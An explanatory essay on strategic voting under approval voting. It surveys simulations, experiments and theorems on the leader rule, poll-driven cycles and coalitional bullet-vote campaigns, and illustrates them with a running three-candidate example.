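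Participants also did not respond clearly to uncertainty. In elections with two winners, hiding three votes changed the best ballot from one approval to two, but the researchers found no significant change in how people voted. Participants mostly declined to approve a candidate worth only a cent to them. Real voters may therefore be fairly good at avoiding gaps and candidates they barely like, but poor at adjusting for the state of the race. Some of this evidence comes from elections for two or three seats, where the calculation is different.

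### What happens when many voters calculate

A strategy that is best for one voter might still be bad for the electorate if everyone uses it. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, tested this by simulating 2,000 elections for each combination of settings, each with 2,001 voters and three candidates. Sincere voters approved every candidate they rated above their own average. Strategic voters used a noisy estimate of the candidates' support to calculate the chances of near-ties, then applied the same inequality as above.

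Both kinds of electorate usually elected the candidate with the highest total value across all voters because of the values in the formula. In one set of elections, Lehtinen made x more attractive to the voters who ranked x second, and y less attractive to those who ranked y second. When the estimates covered only first-choice support, about 87 percent of the strategic voters who ranked x second approved x. The corresponding figures were about 50 percent for z and 12 percent for y. Even voters who considered only their own interests gave most of their second approvals to the candidate with the broadest appeal.

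Better information sometimes made the outcome worse. When the estimates also reflected how many sincere second approvals each candidate would receive, supporters of y realised that y had no chance. Their p(AB) was close to zero, so nearly all of them approved their second choice, however little they liked that candidate. Their second approvals therefore no longer reflected how strongly they felt about x and z. Meanwhile, some of z's supporters expected a close race with x and withheld their approval from x, and z sometimes won.

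Lehtinen also found that everyone came close to bullet voting only when voters were extremely confident in their estimates. At the highest level of confidence, all three near-tie chances came out as exactly zero in about 42 percent of the simulated elections in one setting, and Lehtinen assumed that voters would then support only their favourite. He notes that rounding in the program may have exaggerated this effect. At a more plausible level of confidence, the three chances were never all zero, and some voters always had a reason to approve a second candidate.

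Lehtinen overstates his case when he writes that voters approve a second candidate only if they think their favourite has no chance. By his own formula, a voter who values B at 9 should approve B even when A is a serious contender, unless a near-tie between A and B is more than nine times as likely as one between B and C. He also acknowledges that his simulated races were closer than most real ones, because every ranking of the candidates was equally likely.

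A more serious limit of these simulations is that all the voters behaved the same way. Lehtinen (2010), in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, mixed strategic and sincere voters. When a random half of the voters were strategic, the results remained reasonably good. When only the supporters of certain candidates were strategic, the results could be very bad. Lehtinen had expected approval voting to handle such differences well, but found that plurality voting handled them better.

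The worst cases arose because strategic voters approve far fewer second choices than sincere voters do. In one set of simulations, only candidate z's supporters voted strategically. They withheld most of their second approvals from x, the candidate with the highest total value, while supporters of x and y continued to approve z sincerely. As a result, z won almost every time. This left the electorate as a whole worse off but benefited z's supporters, so they had no reason to return to sincere voting. Under plurality, a group whose strategic voting lowered total value usually hurt itself too.

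Lehtinen saw no particular reason to expect strategic voters to be concentrated in one camp, so thought the result might be less damaging to approval voting than it looked. But a campaign that asks only A's supporters to bullet vote would be such a reason.

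## Using polls to choose the ballot

Many voters know from the polls who is first and who is second, which is all they need to know to use the leader rule. A voter who follows it approves every candidate they prefer to the leader, plus the leader if they prefer the leader to the runner-up, and nobody else.

For a supporter of A who ranks B second and C last, the rule gives these ballots.

| Leader | Runner-up | Ballot | Reason |
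|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | A | The voter likes nobody better than A and prefers A to the runner-up |
| B | A | A | The voter prefers A to B |
| B | C | A and B | The voter prefers A to B, and B to C |
| C | A or B | A and B | The voter prefers both to C |

The cut-off always falls just above or just below the leader, so the ballot is sincere.

Laslier derived the rule in 2006, calling it the "lexicographic response", and renamed it in *The Leader Rule* (2009). The computer scientist Rob LeGrand had apparently found it in 2002, according to a post by eigentaylor, *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting*. It appears as "strategy A" in his dissertation on software that votes on people's behalf, *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting* (2008).

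The dissertation also covers "strategy T", a rule of thumb that advocates of approval voting often recommend, in which a voter approves the front-runner they prefer of the top two and everyone they like better. For a supporter of A, the two rules differ only when C leads and A is second. Strategy T then gives a bullet vote for A, while the leader rule adds B. The extra approval does not affect the race between A and C. It matters only if B somehow reaches first place, and B would then be more likely to tie with C, the leader, than with A.

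eigentaylor's example is a Gore supporter in the 2000 US presidential election who preferred Ralph Nader to George W. Bush, supposing an approval election decided by the national vote. With Gore ahead, this voter approves only Gore. With Bush ahead, the voter approves Nader too, although Nader was so far behind that the choice hardly mattered.

### Why the likeliest tie decides the ballot

In Laslier's model, voters know how many votes each candidate should receive, but each of those votes has the same small chance of going unrecorded, independently of the rest. Laslier mentions the nickname "Florida tremble" for this assumption, after the disputed Florida count of 2000. Without these errors, a candidate with a clear lead would be certain to win and no single ballot would matter.

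With honest totals of 48 for A, 59 for B and 40 for C, A ties B only if B loses 11 more votes than A. B and C tie for first place only if B loses 19 more votes than C and A also loses several, since otherwise A would be ahead of both. If each vote has a 1 in 200 chance of being lost, a near-tie between A and B is more than a billion billion times as likely as one between B and C. This ratio grows without limit as the electorate grows, provided the vote shares stay the same.

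Laslier proves that this pattern holds generally. If no two candidates have the same expected total, any trailing candidate's most likely tie is with the leader, and the leader's is with the runner-up. Ties among three or more candidates are negligible by comparison. In a large enough electorate, a voter deciding whether to approve a candidate can therefore consider only that candidate's most likely tie. This means comparing the leader with the runner-up and every other candidate with the leader.

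In a large enough electorate, how strongly voters feel does not affect their ballots, because the actual ratio exceeds a voter's break-even ratio, however high that is. All 33 members of A's camp therefore cast the same ballot, whether or not they find B acceptable.

### The rule in the running electorate

Suppose a poll reports the honest totals, everyone applies the leader rule, and a second poll then reports the new totals.

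| Ballots | A's camp (33) | B's camp (27) | C's camp (40) | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 24 approve A and B; 9 A only | 15 approve B and A; 12 B only | 8 approve C and B; 32 C only | 48 | 59 | 40 |
| After the first poll | A | B | C and B | 33 | 67 | 40 |
| After the second poll | A and B | B | C | 33 | 60 | 40 |

The first poll has B ahead of A, so the 24 voters in A's camp drop B. C's supporters see the same poll and like A least, so the 32 who had voted for C alone now add B. B has a net gain of 8 approvals. A loses the 15 approvals from B's camp and falls to third place.

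In the second poll, C is the runner-up. All of A's camp now approve B to keep C out, while C's camp stops approving B. B finishes with 60 votes. A third poll would show the same leader and runner-up, so nobody would change their vote again. The 24 gain nothing from their bullet votes, because approvals from C's camp keep B in the lead in the first round, and by the second the 24 want to approve B themselves to keep C out.

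### When the Condorcet winner wins

Laslier calls a set of totals an equilibrium if voters who expect those totals cast ballots that produce them. The totals 33, 60 and 40 are an example. Laslier proves two results for large electorates in which no voter is indifferent between candidates:

- If an equilibrium has no tie for first or second place, its winner is the Condorcet winner.
- If there is a Condorcet winner with a unique best contender, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner wins it. The best contender is the rival whom the most voters prefer to the Condorcet winner.

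The first result holds because every voter under the leader rule approves exactly one of the top two candidates. Their shares therefore add up to 100 percent, and the leader has more than half. The runner-up has less than half, and every other candidate has fewer votes than the runner-up. Voters approve a trailing candidate exactly when they prefer that candidate to the leader, so only a minority prefers any given rival to the leader.

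The final totals in the running electorate are head-to-head results of this kind. B beats C by 60 to 40, and A gets 33 against B. C is B's unique best contender, so the theorem applies.

When there is no Condorcet winner, a majority prefers some other candidate to whoever leads the polls. That other candidate then overtakes the leader, so there can be no equilibrium without ties. Laslier concedes that approval voting does not solve this problem, which majority rule also has.

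### When the polls are wrong or too close

In the running example, a badly mistaken first poll does not change the eventual result. Whichever two candidates the poll puts first and second, B gets at least 60 votes if everyone then follows the rule. A does best if the poll wrongly shows C in the lead. Supporters of A and B then approve both A and B, who tie at 60 votes, but B would lead again after a second, accurate poll.

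*The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* argues that a voter can safely mistake the order of the top two, since the ballot will still include exactly one of them. This is right, but mistaking who is second can lead to a worse result. When B leads, a supporter of A should cast a bullet vote if A is second and approve B as well if C is second. A poll may not show which of them is second when the margin is as small as in the final totals above, where C is only seven votes ahead of A.

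If everyone believes the same wrong poll, B still wins, because C's camp again approves B as well. The danger is greater when the camps believe different polls. Suppose A's supporters think A is second and C's supporters think C is. All three camps then follow the leader rule correctly and vote only for their favourites, so the totals for A, B and C are 33, 27 and 40, and C wins. Close races for second place are common, and each camp has a motive to believe the poll that favours its candidate. Laslier calls the assumption of a unique best contender "innocuous" because exact ties are rare, but camps can disagree about who is second without an exact tie. A campaign for bullet votes can also distort the polls.

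The rule also assumes much smaller errors than real polls have. Suppose a poll shows 48 votes for A, 59 for B and 40 for C, and each candidate's final total differs from the poll by an independent, normally distributed error. An A–B near-tie is about 18 times as likely as a B–C near-tie if the standard deviation is 5 votes, but only about 2.9 times as likely if it is 10. A supporter of A who values B at 8, and so has a break-even ratio of 4, should follow the leader rule in the first case and approve B in the second. The rule is therefore a good guide late in a well-polled race, but a poor one for voters who like B nearly as much as A when the polls are imprecise.

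### Polls that never settle

Brams and Fishburn studied repeated polling in their 1983 book, which predates the leader rule. According to LeGrand, they assumed that voters change their ballots only if those ballots don't separate the top two candidates. These voters then approve whichever of the two they prefer, along with everyone they like more than that candidate. In the running example, this produces the same totals as the leader rule: first 33, 67 and 40, then 33, 60 and 40.

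In a variant where voters return to their original ballots whenever those separate the top two, the totals never settle. After the second poll, the 15 members of B's camp who honestly approve A do so again, which lifts A to 48 and back into second place. A's camp then drops B again, and the totals alternate between 33, 67, 40 and 48, 60, 40. The instability does not change the winner in this example, since B wins every time.

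Brams and Fishburn gave an example in which polling leads to a cycle even though there is a Condorcet winner. Laslier objected that Brams and Fishburn had to assume voters react in particular, changing ways. Later examples don't have this weakness. In one by LeGrand, which *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* reproduces, 100 voters consistently apply the leader rule to four candidates, a, b, c and d. Candidate b is the Condorcet winner but beats the others narrowly, by 52 to 48, 51 to 49 and 56 to 44. Of the others, a beats d, d beats c and c beats a, all by wide margins.

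| Order in the last poll | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | Votes for d | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d first, b second | 73 | 56 | 39 | 44 | a |
| a first, b second | 48 | 52 | 66 | 27 | c |
| c first, b second | 34 | 51 | 49 | 61 | d |

Candidate b always has a majority but always comes second. There is an equilibrium in which b wins, as Laslier's theorem requires, but voters reach it only if they start out expecting b to lead.

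eigentaylor doesn't regard this as a failure, since each new winner has broad approval and a majority prefers that winner to the candidate everyone expected. Both points are correct, but a majority also prefers b to each of these winners, and who takes office depends on how many polls come before election day.

Cycles of this kind need at least four candidates. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2020) includes a proof that with three candidates, strict preferences and no ties, repeated polls always lead to the Condorcet winner if there is one. Whatever the last poll showed, more than half the voters approve the Condorcet winner. Once that candidate leads, no rival can get approval from half the voters.

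The guarantee fails if some voters only ever approve their favourite. In Kloeckner's example, 12 voters choose among three candidates. Five always approve only one candidate, whom the other seven like least. Those seven are split into two camps, one for each remaining candidate. The first poll shows the Condorcet winner ahead, so the two camps stop approving each other's candidates, and the next poll shows their last choice ahead. They then start approving each other's candidates again, and the cycle repeats. It continues even if 15 percent of voters ignore each new poll.

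The electorate in the running example can have the same problem. If C's supporters always vote for C alone, the honest poll leads to totals of 33 for A, 27 for B and 40 for C, so C wins. The next poll leads A's and B's supporters to approve both candidates, who tie at 60. After the poll that follows, each camp votes only for its own candidate again. If the first poll had shown C in second place, B would have settled at 60 votes. Kloeckner thinks it is realistic that an anti-establishment candidate's supporters would refuse to approve anyone else if they see the other candidates as much the same.

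Kloeckner also estimated how common these failures are by generating 100,000 random six-candidate electorates for each of several settings. The figures below give the share of electorates with a Condorcet winner in which some starting poll leads to a cycle or equilibrium that at least sometimes elects someone else.

| How voters form their rankings | Everyone follows the leader rule | Voters never approve candidates below a personal limit |
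|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| By distance on one left–right line | 0.0% | 15% |
| By distance on two political dimensions | 0.2% | 7.8% |
| By distance on three political dimensions | 0.2% | 6.0% |

The leader rule works best on a single left–right line, where Kloeckner proves that repeated polls always settle on the Condorcet winner. Refusals also do the most damage there. The electorate in the running example lies on such a line, with B between A and C.

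Kloeckner concludes from these figures that voters who expect one another to act as a group may do better by refusing to approve a Condorcet winner they dislike. Laslier's voter, by contrast, considers only what one ballot can do while all the others stay fixed.

### Small electorates and random turnout

Laslier's theorem also depends on having many voters. De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier give examples in which small groups of strategic voters fail to elect the Condorcet winner. One example has six voters and three candidates, x, y and z. Two voters rank them x, y, z, two rank them y, z, x, and two rank them z, y, x. Everyone values their first choice at 3, their second at 1 and their last at 0. Repeatedly discarding every ballot that is never better than some alternative leaves only bullet votes. The three candidates then tie, so y, the Condorcet winner, has the same chance of winning as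 x, who would lose to either rival by four votes to two.

In another example, the Condorcet winner gets no votes. Each of three voters has a different favourite, worth 10, and values a fourth candidate at 3 and the other two voters' favourites at 1 and 0. A majority prefers the fourth candidate to each of the others, but the same process of elimination leaves only bullet votes, so the three favourites tie. The tie is worth 3.67 on average to every voter, more than the 3 from a certain win for the fourth candidate. The example therefore counts against approval voting only if electing the Condorcet winner matters more than what the voters expect to gain.

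The paper's example of a stable gapped ballot is harder to defend. The Condorcet winner has only a 1 in 64 chance of winning, while the candidate who would lose to every other candidate head-to-head has a 31 in 64 chance. With the same preferences, the only stable outcome under plurality voting elects the Condorcet winner. All these examples involve a handful of voters and frequent ties, which Laslier's theorem excludes.

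The leader rule can also fail in large electorates if the uncertainty comes from turnout. In a Poisson voting game, the number of voters is random, so the totals of candidates who share supporters rise and fall together. In the running example, 39 honest ballots approve both A and B, and these can't affect the margin between them. B's 11-vote lead over A depends on the 20 ballots that approve B without A and the 9 that approve A without B. B's 19-vote lead over C depends on the 51 ballots that approve B without C and the 32 that approve C without B.

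In such a game, the chance that two groups of ballots turn out equal in size falls exponentially as the electorate grows, at a rate given by the squared difference between the square roots of their expected sizes. Per hundred voters, the rates are

**A–B: (√20 − √9)² ≈ 2.17**

**B–C: (√51 − √32)² ≈ 2.20**

The two near-ties therefore become rare at almost the same rate, although C is well behind A. If one more member of A's camp approved B, the rates would be about 2.70 and 2.42. In a large electorate, a B–C near-tie would then be much more likely than the other, and A's supporters should approve B. Under the leader rule, they would still cast bullet votes, because A would still be second.

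In 2010, Núñez used a game of this kind to show that approval voting can have an equilibrium in which the Condorcet winner loses. In *Voter coordination in elections*, Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023) proved that with three candidates, a Condorcet winner always wins in at least one equilibrium if every possible ranking has some supporters. They also searched 10,000 random sets of three-candidate rankings for equilibria of the type in Núñez's example, where the Condorcet winner loses and only rankings matter, not strength of preference. Such equilibria existed in 0.1 percent of the cases with a Condorcet winner.

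They also simulated campaigns with repeated polls. After each poll, some voters switched to their best ballot, based on a weighted average of the current and earlier polls. When there was a Condorcet winner, approval voting settled in 99.97 percent of the simulations and elected that candidate in 99.96 percent. Plurality elected the Condorcet winner in 66.1 percent. Without a Condorcet winner, approval voting settled in only 19.3 percent.

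These results suggest that the counterexamples are rare when voters respond well to shared information, but they are weaker evidence of this when a campaign persuades one camp to ignore the polls.

### What people do with vote totals

No experiment described here tests the leader rule directly, but in *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments*, Scheuerman and colleagues recorded how people chose approval ballots after seeing a running count. All 104 participants voted first in elections with one winner, then in elections with two or three winners, where the leader rule doesn't apply. In the one-winner elections, only 25.6 percent of ballots were the best available.

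One of these elections shows how the leader rule can fail when the race for second place is close. A candidate worth nothing to the participant led with four votes. Four others had three votes each and were worth 25, 10, 5 and 1 cents. Under the rule, the participant approves all four, which creates a five-way tie worth 8.2 cents on average. A bullet vote for the 25-cent candidate creates a two-way tie worth 12.5 cents on average. In this election and a similar one, participants most often approved two or three candidates, so many would have earned more on average by casting a bullet vote.

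Participants were more cautious when they risked a bad outcome. In another election, a candidate who would cost the participant a dollar was tied for the lead with the participant's favourite and a third candidate. When all the other votes were in, a bullet vote was enough to elect the favourite, and 46.1 percent cast one. When three votes were still to come, only 23.1 percent did. The best choice was then to approve everyone except the costly candidate, but only 17.3 percent did so.

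Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, used data from the same experiment to test several models of how people vote. A model of perfectly calculated voting correctly predicted 24.7 percent of one-winner ballots, and their own model predicted 58.1 percent. Their model assumes that voters multiply each candidate's value by the candidate's apparent chance of winning, then approve everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The comparison gives their model an advantage, because they fitted it to each participant's other ballots, while the other model had no parameters to fit.

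Under the leader rule, the 24 voters in A's camp drop B because B leads and A is second. Under the threshold model, they are more likely to approve B as B gets stronger, because B's value to them stays the same while B's apparent chance of winning rises. If real voters follow the threshold model, a poll showing B ahead of A will not by itself lead A's supporters to cast bullet votes, so A's campaign would have to ask them to.

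## How much a campaign can gain by asking for bullet votes

Suppose A's campaign asks its supporters to stop approving B, and nobody outside A's camp changes a ballot. If d supporters comply, B's total falls by d and the totals of A and C stay the same. The request can therefore help A only by lowering B's total.

If everyone votes honestly, A, B and C get a, b and c approvals, and s voters in A's camp approve B as their second choice. If d of these voters drop B, A finishes ahead of B when d > b − a. Since d can't exceed s, this is possible only if a > b − s, the number of approvals B gets from outside A's camp. A must also finish ahead of C, which requires a > c because dropping B changes neither total. **The campaign can therefore elect A only if A already has more votes than C, and more votes than B gets from outside A's camp.** If both conditions hold, it needs b − a + 1 supporters to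 drop B.

The electorate in the running example meets both conditions. A has 48 votes and C has 40. B gets 35 approvals from outside A's camp, 27 from B's own supporters and 8 from C's. The last column of the table shows how many of C's supporters would then have to add B for B to win outright again.

| Supporters of A who drop B | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Result | Supporters of C needed to restore B |
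|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 59 | 40 | B wins by 11 | – |
| 11 | 48 | 48 | 40 | A and B tie | 1 |
| 12 | 48 | 47 | 40 | A wins by 1 | 2 |
| 19 | 48 | 40 | 40 | A wins by 8 | 9 |
| 24 | 48 | 35 | 40 | A wins by 8 | 14 |

A wins if 12 of the 24 cast bullet votes. Further bullet votes widen A's lead over B but don't change the winner. Beyond 19, C is A's closest rival, so A's winning margin stops growing.

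Small changes in the honest ballots can make it impossible for the campaign to elect A. If 21 of C's supporters approved B instead of 8, B would have 48 votes from outside A's camp, and A could at best tie. If 6 of B's supporters approved A instead of 15, A would have 39 votes, one fewer than C. Bullet votes could not then elect A, and if 20 or more of the 24 A supporters who also approve B dropped B, C would win.

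### Dropped approvals and new approvals

A supporter who stops approving B improves A's margin over B by one vote and leaves A's margin over C unchanged. A voter who adds an approval for A and changes nothing else improves both margins by one.

All 33 members of A's camp already approve A, so any new approvals must come from other voters. The obvious ones to ask are the 12 members of B's camp who approve only B. If all 12 added A, A would win with 60 votes to B's 59. A would have the same one-vote lead over B if 12 of A's supporters dropped B instead, but would then lead C by only 8 votes rather than 20.

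A campaign will usually find it easier to ask its own supporters to drop a rival than to ask the rival's supporters for help, but this doesn't widen A's narrow lead over C. If A turned out to have 39 votes instead of 48, 12 bullet votes would leave B in first place with 47. With all 24 bullet votes, B would have only 35 and C would win with 40. B's supporters could cause such a shortfall by withdrawing their approval of A.

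The second 12 bullet votes therefore protect A if the polls have underestimated B, but they also take B out of contention, and B is the candidate most likely to stop C if the polls have overestimated A.

### Why a group can gain when no single voter can

B leads 59–48 and would still win if one supporter of A dropped B, or even if ten did. A voter who knew the totals would have no reason to change their ballot on their own.

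If B leads A by 11 votes, twelve voters who approved both can elect A, whom they all prefer, by approving only A. A voter who values A at 10 and B at 6 gains 4. A single voter's bullet vote matters only in the unlikely event that everyone else's ballots produce a near-tie, but a campaign that persuades twelve voters can close the 11-vote gap itself.

Free-riding, where people leave the effort to others and share the benefit, is often a problem for group action but less so here. If exactly 12 voters drop B, any one of them who went back to approving both candidates would leave A and B tied. If 20 drop B, one defection doesn't change the result, so the defector gains nothing. The main reason for a voter to keep approving B is fear that C will win.

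Brams and Sanver distinguish outcomes that can withstand a change of ballots by any one group of like-minded voters from those that can also withstand changes by several groups acting together. In their seven-voter example, candidate a wins with five votes on the ballots most favourable to a. If only the two voters who rank b first drop a and c from their ballots, or only the two who rank d first add b, a still wins. If both pairs act, b beats a by four votes to three, a result all four voters prefer.

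The size of the group needed depends on how close the election is. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) cites a result by Xia for electorates in which every ranking is equally likely. For many standard voting methods, the chance that a group of k voters can change the result to their advantage grows roughly in proportion to k divided by the square root of the number of voters, until it levels off. Among a million voters, a group of about a thousand would have a substantial chance.

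Such electorates produce very close races. With a million voters and the same vote shares as in the running example, B would lead A by 110,000 votes, and 110,001 of A's supporters would have to stop approving B for A to win.

### How C's supporters can rescue B

C's 40 supporters all prefer B to A, but only 8 of them approve B. After all 24 supporters of A drop B, A is likely to win, which is the worst result for the 32 C supporters who don't approve B. If 14 of them add B, B wins with 49 votes to A's 48 and C's 40. They can do this without withdrawing their votes for C.

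Full compliance in A's camp can't prevent this. C's camp would then need 14 voters to add B, instead of the 2 it would need after 12 bullet votes, but it has 32. If they followed the leader rule, all 32 would add B, because A leads and they prefer B to A. B would then have 67 votes.

A nine-voter example from Brams and Sanver works in the same way. Four voters rank three candidates a, c, b; two rank them b, c, a; and three rank them c, b, a. If everyone casts a bullet vote, a wins with four votes, although a is the last choice of the other five voters. The two supporters of b can then approve c as well, and c wins with five.

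They prove that if a candidate can withstand every possible coalition on some set of sincere ballots, that candidate is the unique Condorcet winner. Those ballots are the candidate's critical profile. In B's critical profile, B gets 100 votes and A gets 33. If all 33 of A's supporters dropped B, B would still win by 67 votes to 33.

In the honest ballots, unlike in this profile, 32 supporters of C withhold approval from B and 15 supporters of B approve A. These differences turn A's 34-vote defeat by B into a 13-vote win. A's campaign depends on both groups continuing to vote as they did before.

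C's supporters may have good reasons not to add B. Some may find B unacceptable, and others may hope that C can close the eight-vote gap with A. They also need to learn of A's campaign in time to respond, so they are more likely to add B if polls show the effect of the bullet votes than if A's supporters change their ballots on the last day.

In simulations by Durand and colleagues, repeated polls nearly always led to the Condorcet winner. Approval voting kept its advantage over plurality even when they added expressive voters, who vote to state an opinion rather than to affect the result. These findings offer some reassurance for B, but a late campaign in one camp gives the other camps no chance to adjust.

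### Finding the cheapest campaign

*Campaign Management under Approval-Driven Voting Rules* (Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind, 2015) examines the cheapest way for such a campaign to make a given candidate win. In its model, each voter ranks the candidates and approves a certain number of them from the top. The campaign can pay to raise or lower a voter's number of approvals, and a larger change never costs less than a smaller one in the same direction.

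Schlotter and colleagues call this "support bribery", but the money could also pay for legitimate persuasion, such as advertising. Asking supporters to bullet vote is the special case in which the campaign can only reduce the number of candidates each voter approves. They suggest that voters may be more willing to change how many candidates they approve than to change their ranking. This seems right for the 24 voters, who can drop B without changing their minds about any candidate.

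A's campaign can easily work out whom to persuade. It ranks the 24 supporters by how much each would cost to persuade and chooses the cheapest 12, or the cheapest 11 if a tie counts as a win, as it does in this model. If it could also approach the other camps, persuading one of the 12 supporters of B who might add A, or one of the 8 supporters of C who might drop B, would help just as much against B. The campaign would then choose the cheapest 12 of these 44 voters.

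With many candidates, a voter who adds one to their ballot and leaves no gaps in their ranking must also approve everyone they rank higher. Those rivals gain votes too, so the campaign may have to persuade other voters to drop them.

The general problem is NP-hard under approval voting, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Schlotter and colleagues prove that it remains NP-hard even if each added or dropped approval costs the same and the voters' preferences fit a single left–right line. If a standard conjecture holds, no method is efficient in general even when only a few approvals have to change.

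Campaigns that only remove approvals, or only add them, are easier to plan when few changes are needed. For removals, planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the election for a fixed number of changes. But the guaranteed upper limit on that time grows exponentially with the square of the number of changes, so the guarantee is of little practical use to a campaign that needs dozens of them.

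For voters on a left–right line, Schlotter and colleagues also describe a method for finding a campaign whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the lowest possible, even when the campaign both adds and removes approvals. This method, too, is efficient only when few approvals need to change.

Their results are less favourable to campaigns under fallback voting, a related method that Brams and Sanver devised. It counts approved candidates rank by rank until someone has a majority. If nobody gets a majority, the candidate with the most approvals wins. The problem is then NP-hard even when the campaign can only remove approvals, and it probably remains intractable when the campaign needs to influence only a few voters.

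The hardness results give B little protection in a three-way race, because they describe the worst cases with many candidates, while A's campaign needs only a sorted list. The campaign's main difficulty is getting the information it needs. The model assumes that every voter's ranking, ballot and price are known, but a campaign may not even know how many of its supporters approve B.

### How often a group could change the winner

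In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) used simulations to estimate how often voters could elect a candidate they prefer to the winner by bullet voting. He started from sincere ballots and counted an election as open to strategy if a losing candidate would win when everyone who preferred that candidate to the winner voted for no one else.

He generated voters in three ways:

- In the spatial model, voters and candidates have random positions on several political issues, and voters prefer the candidates closest to them.
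- In the impartial culture model, each voter assigns each candidate an independent random value, so every ranking is equally likely.
- In the survey model, voters' preferences come from American National Election Studies surveys between 1968 and 2008, in which respondents rated politicians from 0 to 100. He used these ratings to construct 931 contests with three candidates.

He assumed that sincere voters follow Weber's rule for voters without information and approve every above-average candidate.

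Green-Armytage also tested two simpler strategies. In "burying", voters give the current winner the worst possible rating. In an approval election with three candidates, this changes the ballots only of voters who rank the challenger first and the winner second, and who approve both. These voters stop approving the winner, just as A's supporters drop B. In "compromising", voters give the challenger the best possible rating. With three candidates, voters who approve only their favourite also approve their second choice to defeat their last choice, as C's supporters do when they rescue B.

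| Voter model, three candidates | Any group strategy | Dropping a second choice | Adding a second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, four issues, 99 voters | 47.2% | 37.4% | 11.8% |
| US surveys | 57.8% | 49.5% | 21.9% |
| Impartial culture, 29 voters | 83.7% | 61.0% | 45.1% |

A one-sided campaign for bullet votes could therefore have changed the winner in about a third to three-fifths of these elections. Voters had far fewer opportunities to gain by adding a second choice. The last column doesn't show how often a rescue would succeed, though, because it starts from sincere ballots rather than the result of a bullet-vote campaign.

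Approval voting compares poorly with some other methods on this measure. In the spatial model, Green-Armytage found that plurality was open to strategy in 21.2 percent of three-candidate elections and instant runoff in 3.1 percent. In the survey contests, the figures were 28.9 and 3.1 percent. Approval voting also became more vulnerable as the number of candidates grew, and with six candidates it was open to strategy in 85.1 percent of elections in the spatial model.

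With 99 voters, the impartial culture figure for approval voting rises to 98.6 percent, but mainly because the races in that model are so close.

Durand shows that such vulnerability can disappear quickly as more voters share the same ranking. In his model, a fraction θ of voters share one ranking and the rest are spread evenly across all possible rankings. In a large three-candidate plurality election, a group can almost always change the winner if θ is below 1/7 and almost never if it is above.

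Durand leaves approval voting out, but the same calculation is possible for it. Suppose the common ranking is X, Y, Z and half of the voters with each ranking approve two candidates. X wins on sincere ballots. If everyone who prefers Y to X then votes for Y alone, the shares are

**X: θ + 5(1 − θ)/12**

**Y: θ/2 + 7(1 − θ)/12**

Y finishes ahead only if θ is below 1/4, and Z only if θ is below 1/7. Approval voting is therefore still vulnerable at higher levels of agreement than plurality is, but in a large electorate it is enough to protect X if just over a quarter of voters share the same ranking.

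Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) later used far more survey data in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, constructing 126,637 three-candidate elections from German surveys between 1977 and 2008. Approval voting was vulnerable to strategic voting in 28.1 percent of these elections, compared with 22.5 percent for plurality and 2.0 percent for instant runoff.

The German figure for approval voting is about half the earlier American one, possibly because the American study included only respondents who ranked the three candidates without ties. The German study also included respondents who rated two candidates equally, and they may have no reason to drop either from their ballots.

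These percentages measure opportunities and shouldn't be read as forecasts. Green-Armytage and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out how many voters the strategy needs, the risk that it backfires and how easily other voters can block it. The electorate in the running example would count as open to strategy even though A's campaign needs more than a third of A's supporters to change their ballots and 14 supporters of C can undo the gain.

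The estimates also depend on which sincere ballot each voter starts from. Green-Armytage and colleagues say there is no general agreement on what it means to disapprove of a candidate sincerely, and they defend the above-average rule as no less straightforward than any other.

In the running example, A's campaign succeeds only because voters differ in how many candidates they approve. If everyone honestly approved one candidate, C would win with 40 votes, and A's supporters would have no approvals of B to withdraw. If everyone honestly approved two, A would have 60 votes and B would have 100. B would still win with 67 if all 33 of A's supporters dropped B.

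## When both camps bullet vote: how the last choice can win

A one-sided campaign for bullet votes relies on B's supporters continuing to approve A. In the running example, 15 of A's 48 votes come from B's camp. If A's supporters stop approving B, these 15 voters may retaliate by dropping A.

Suppose d of A's supporters drop B and r of B's supporters drop A. A then has 48 − r votes, B has 59 − d, and C still has 40. Each cell of the table gives the winner, followed by the votes for A, B and C.

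| A's supporters who drop B | No retaliation | 2 of B's supporters drop A | 9 drop A | 15 drop A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A (48, 47, 40) | B (46, 47, 40) | B (39, 47, 40) | B (33, 47, 40) |
| 18 | A (48, 41, 40) | A (46, 41, 40) | B (39, 41, 40) | B (33, 41, 40) |
| 20 | A (48, 39, 40) | A (46, 39, 40) | **C (39, 39, 40)** | **C (33, 39, 40)** |
| 24 | A (48, 35, 40) | A (46, 35, 40) | **C (39, 35, 40)** | **C (33, 35, 40)** |

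After 12 of A's supporters bullet vote, B can regain the win if two of B's supporters retaliate by dropping A. Each further bullet vote for A requires one more retaliator, up to 18 bullet votes and 8 retaliators. If 19 of A's supporters drop B, B can at best tie with C. If 20 or more do, B falls behind C, and retaliation can only change the winner from A to C. **C wins outright when at least 20 of A's supporters drop B and at least 9 of B's supporters drop A.** If everyone who can withdraw their approval of the rival candidate does so, C wins with 40 votes to B's 35 and A's 33, although 60 of the 100 voters rank C last.

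Either camp can prevent a win for C by limiting its bullet voting. B stays ahead of C if no more than 18 of A's supporters drop B, and A stays ahead of C if no more than 7 of B's supporters drop A. Having seven supporters drop A would be a sensible precaution for B's camp, because A would then need 19 bullet votes to win instead of 12. But if nine drop A, C could win, and few campaigns can control their supporters that precisely.

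C's supporters can increase the danger by bullet voting themselves. Eight of them also approve B, and they have a reason to stop once C has a chance of winning. If all eight stopped, 12 bullet votes in A's camp would be enough to put B behind C. If everyone in all three camps cast a bullet vote, C would win, as under plurality.

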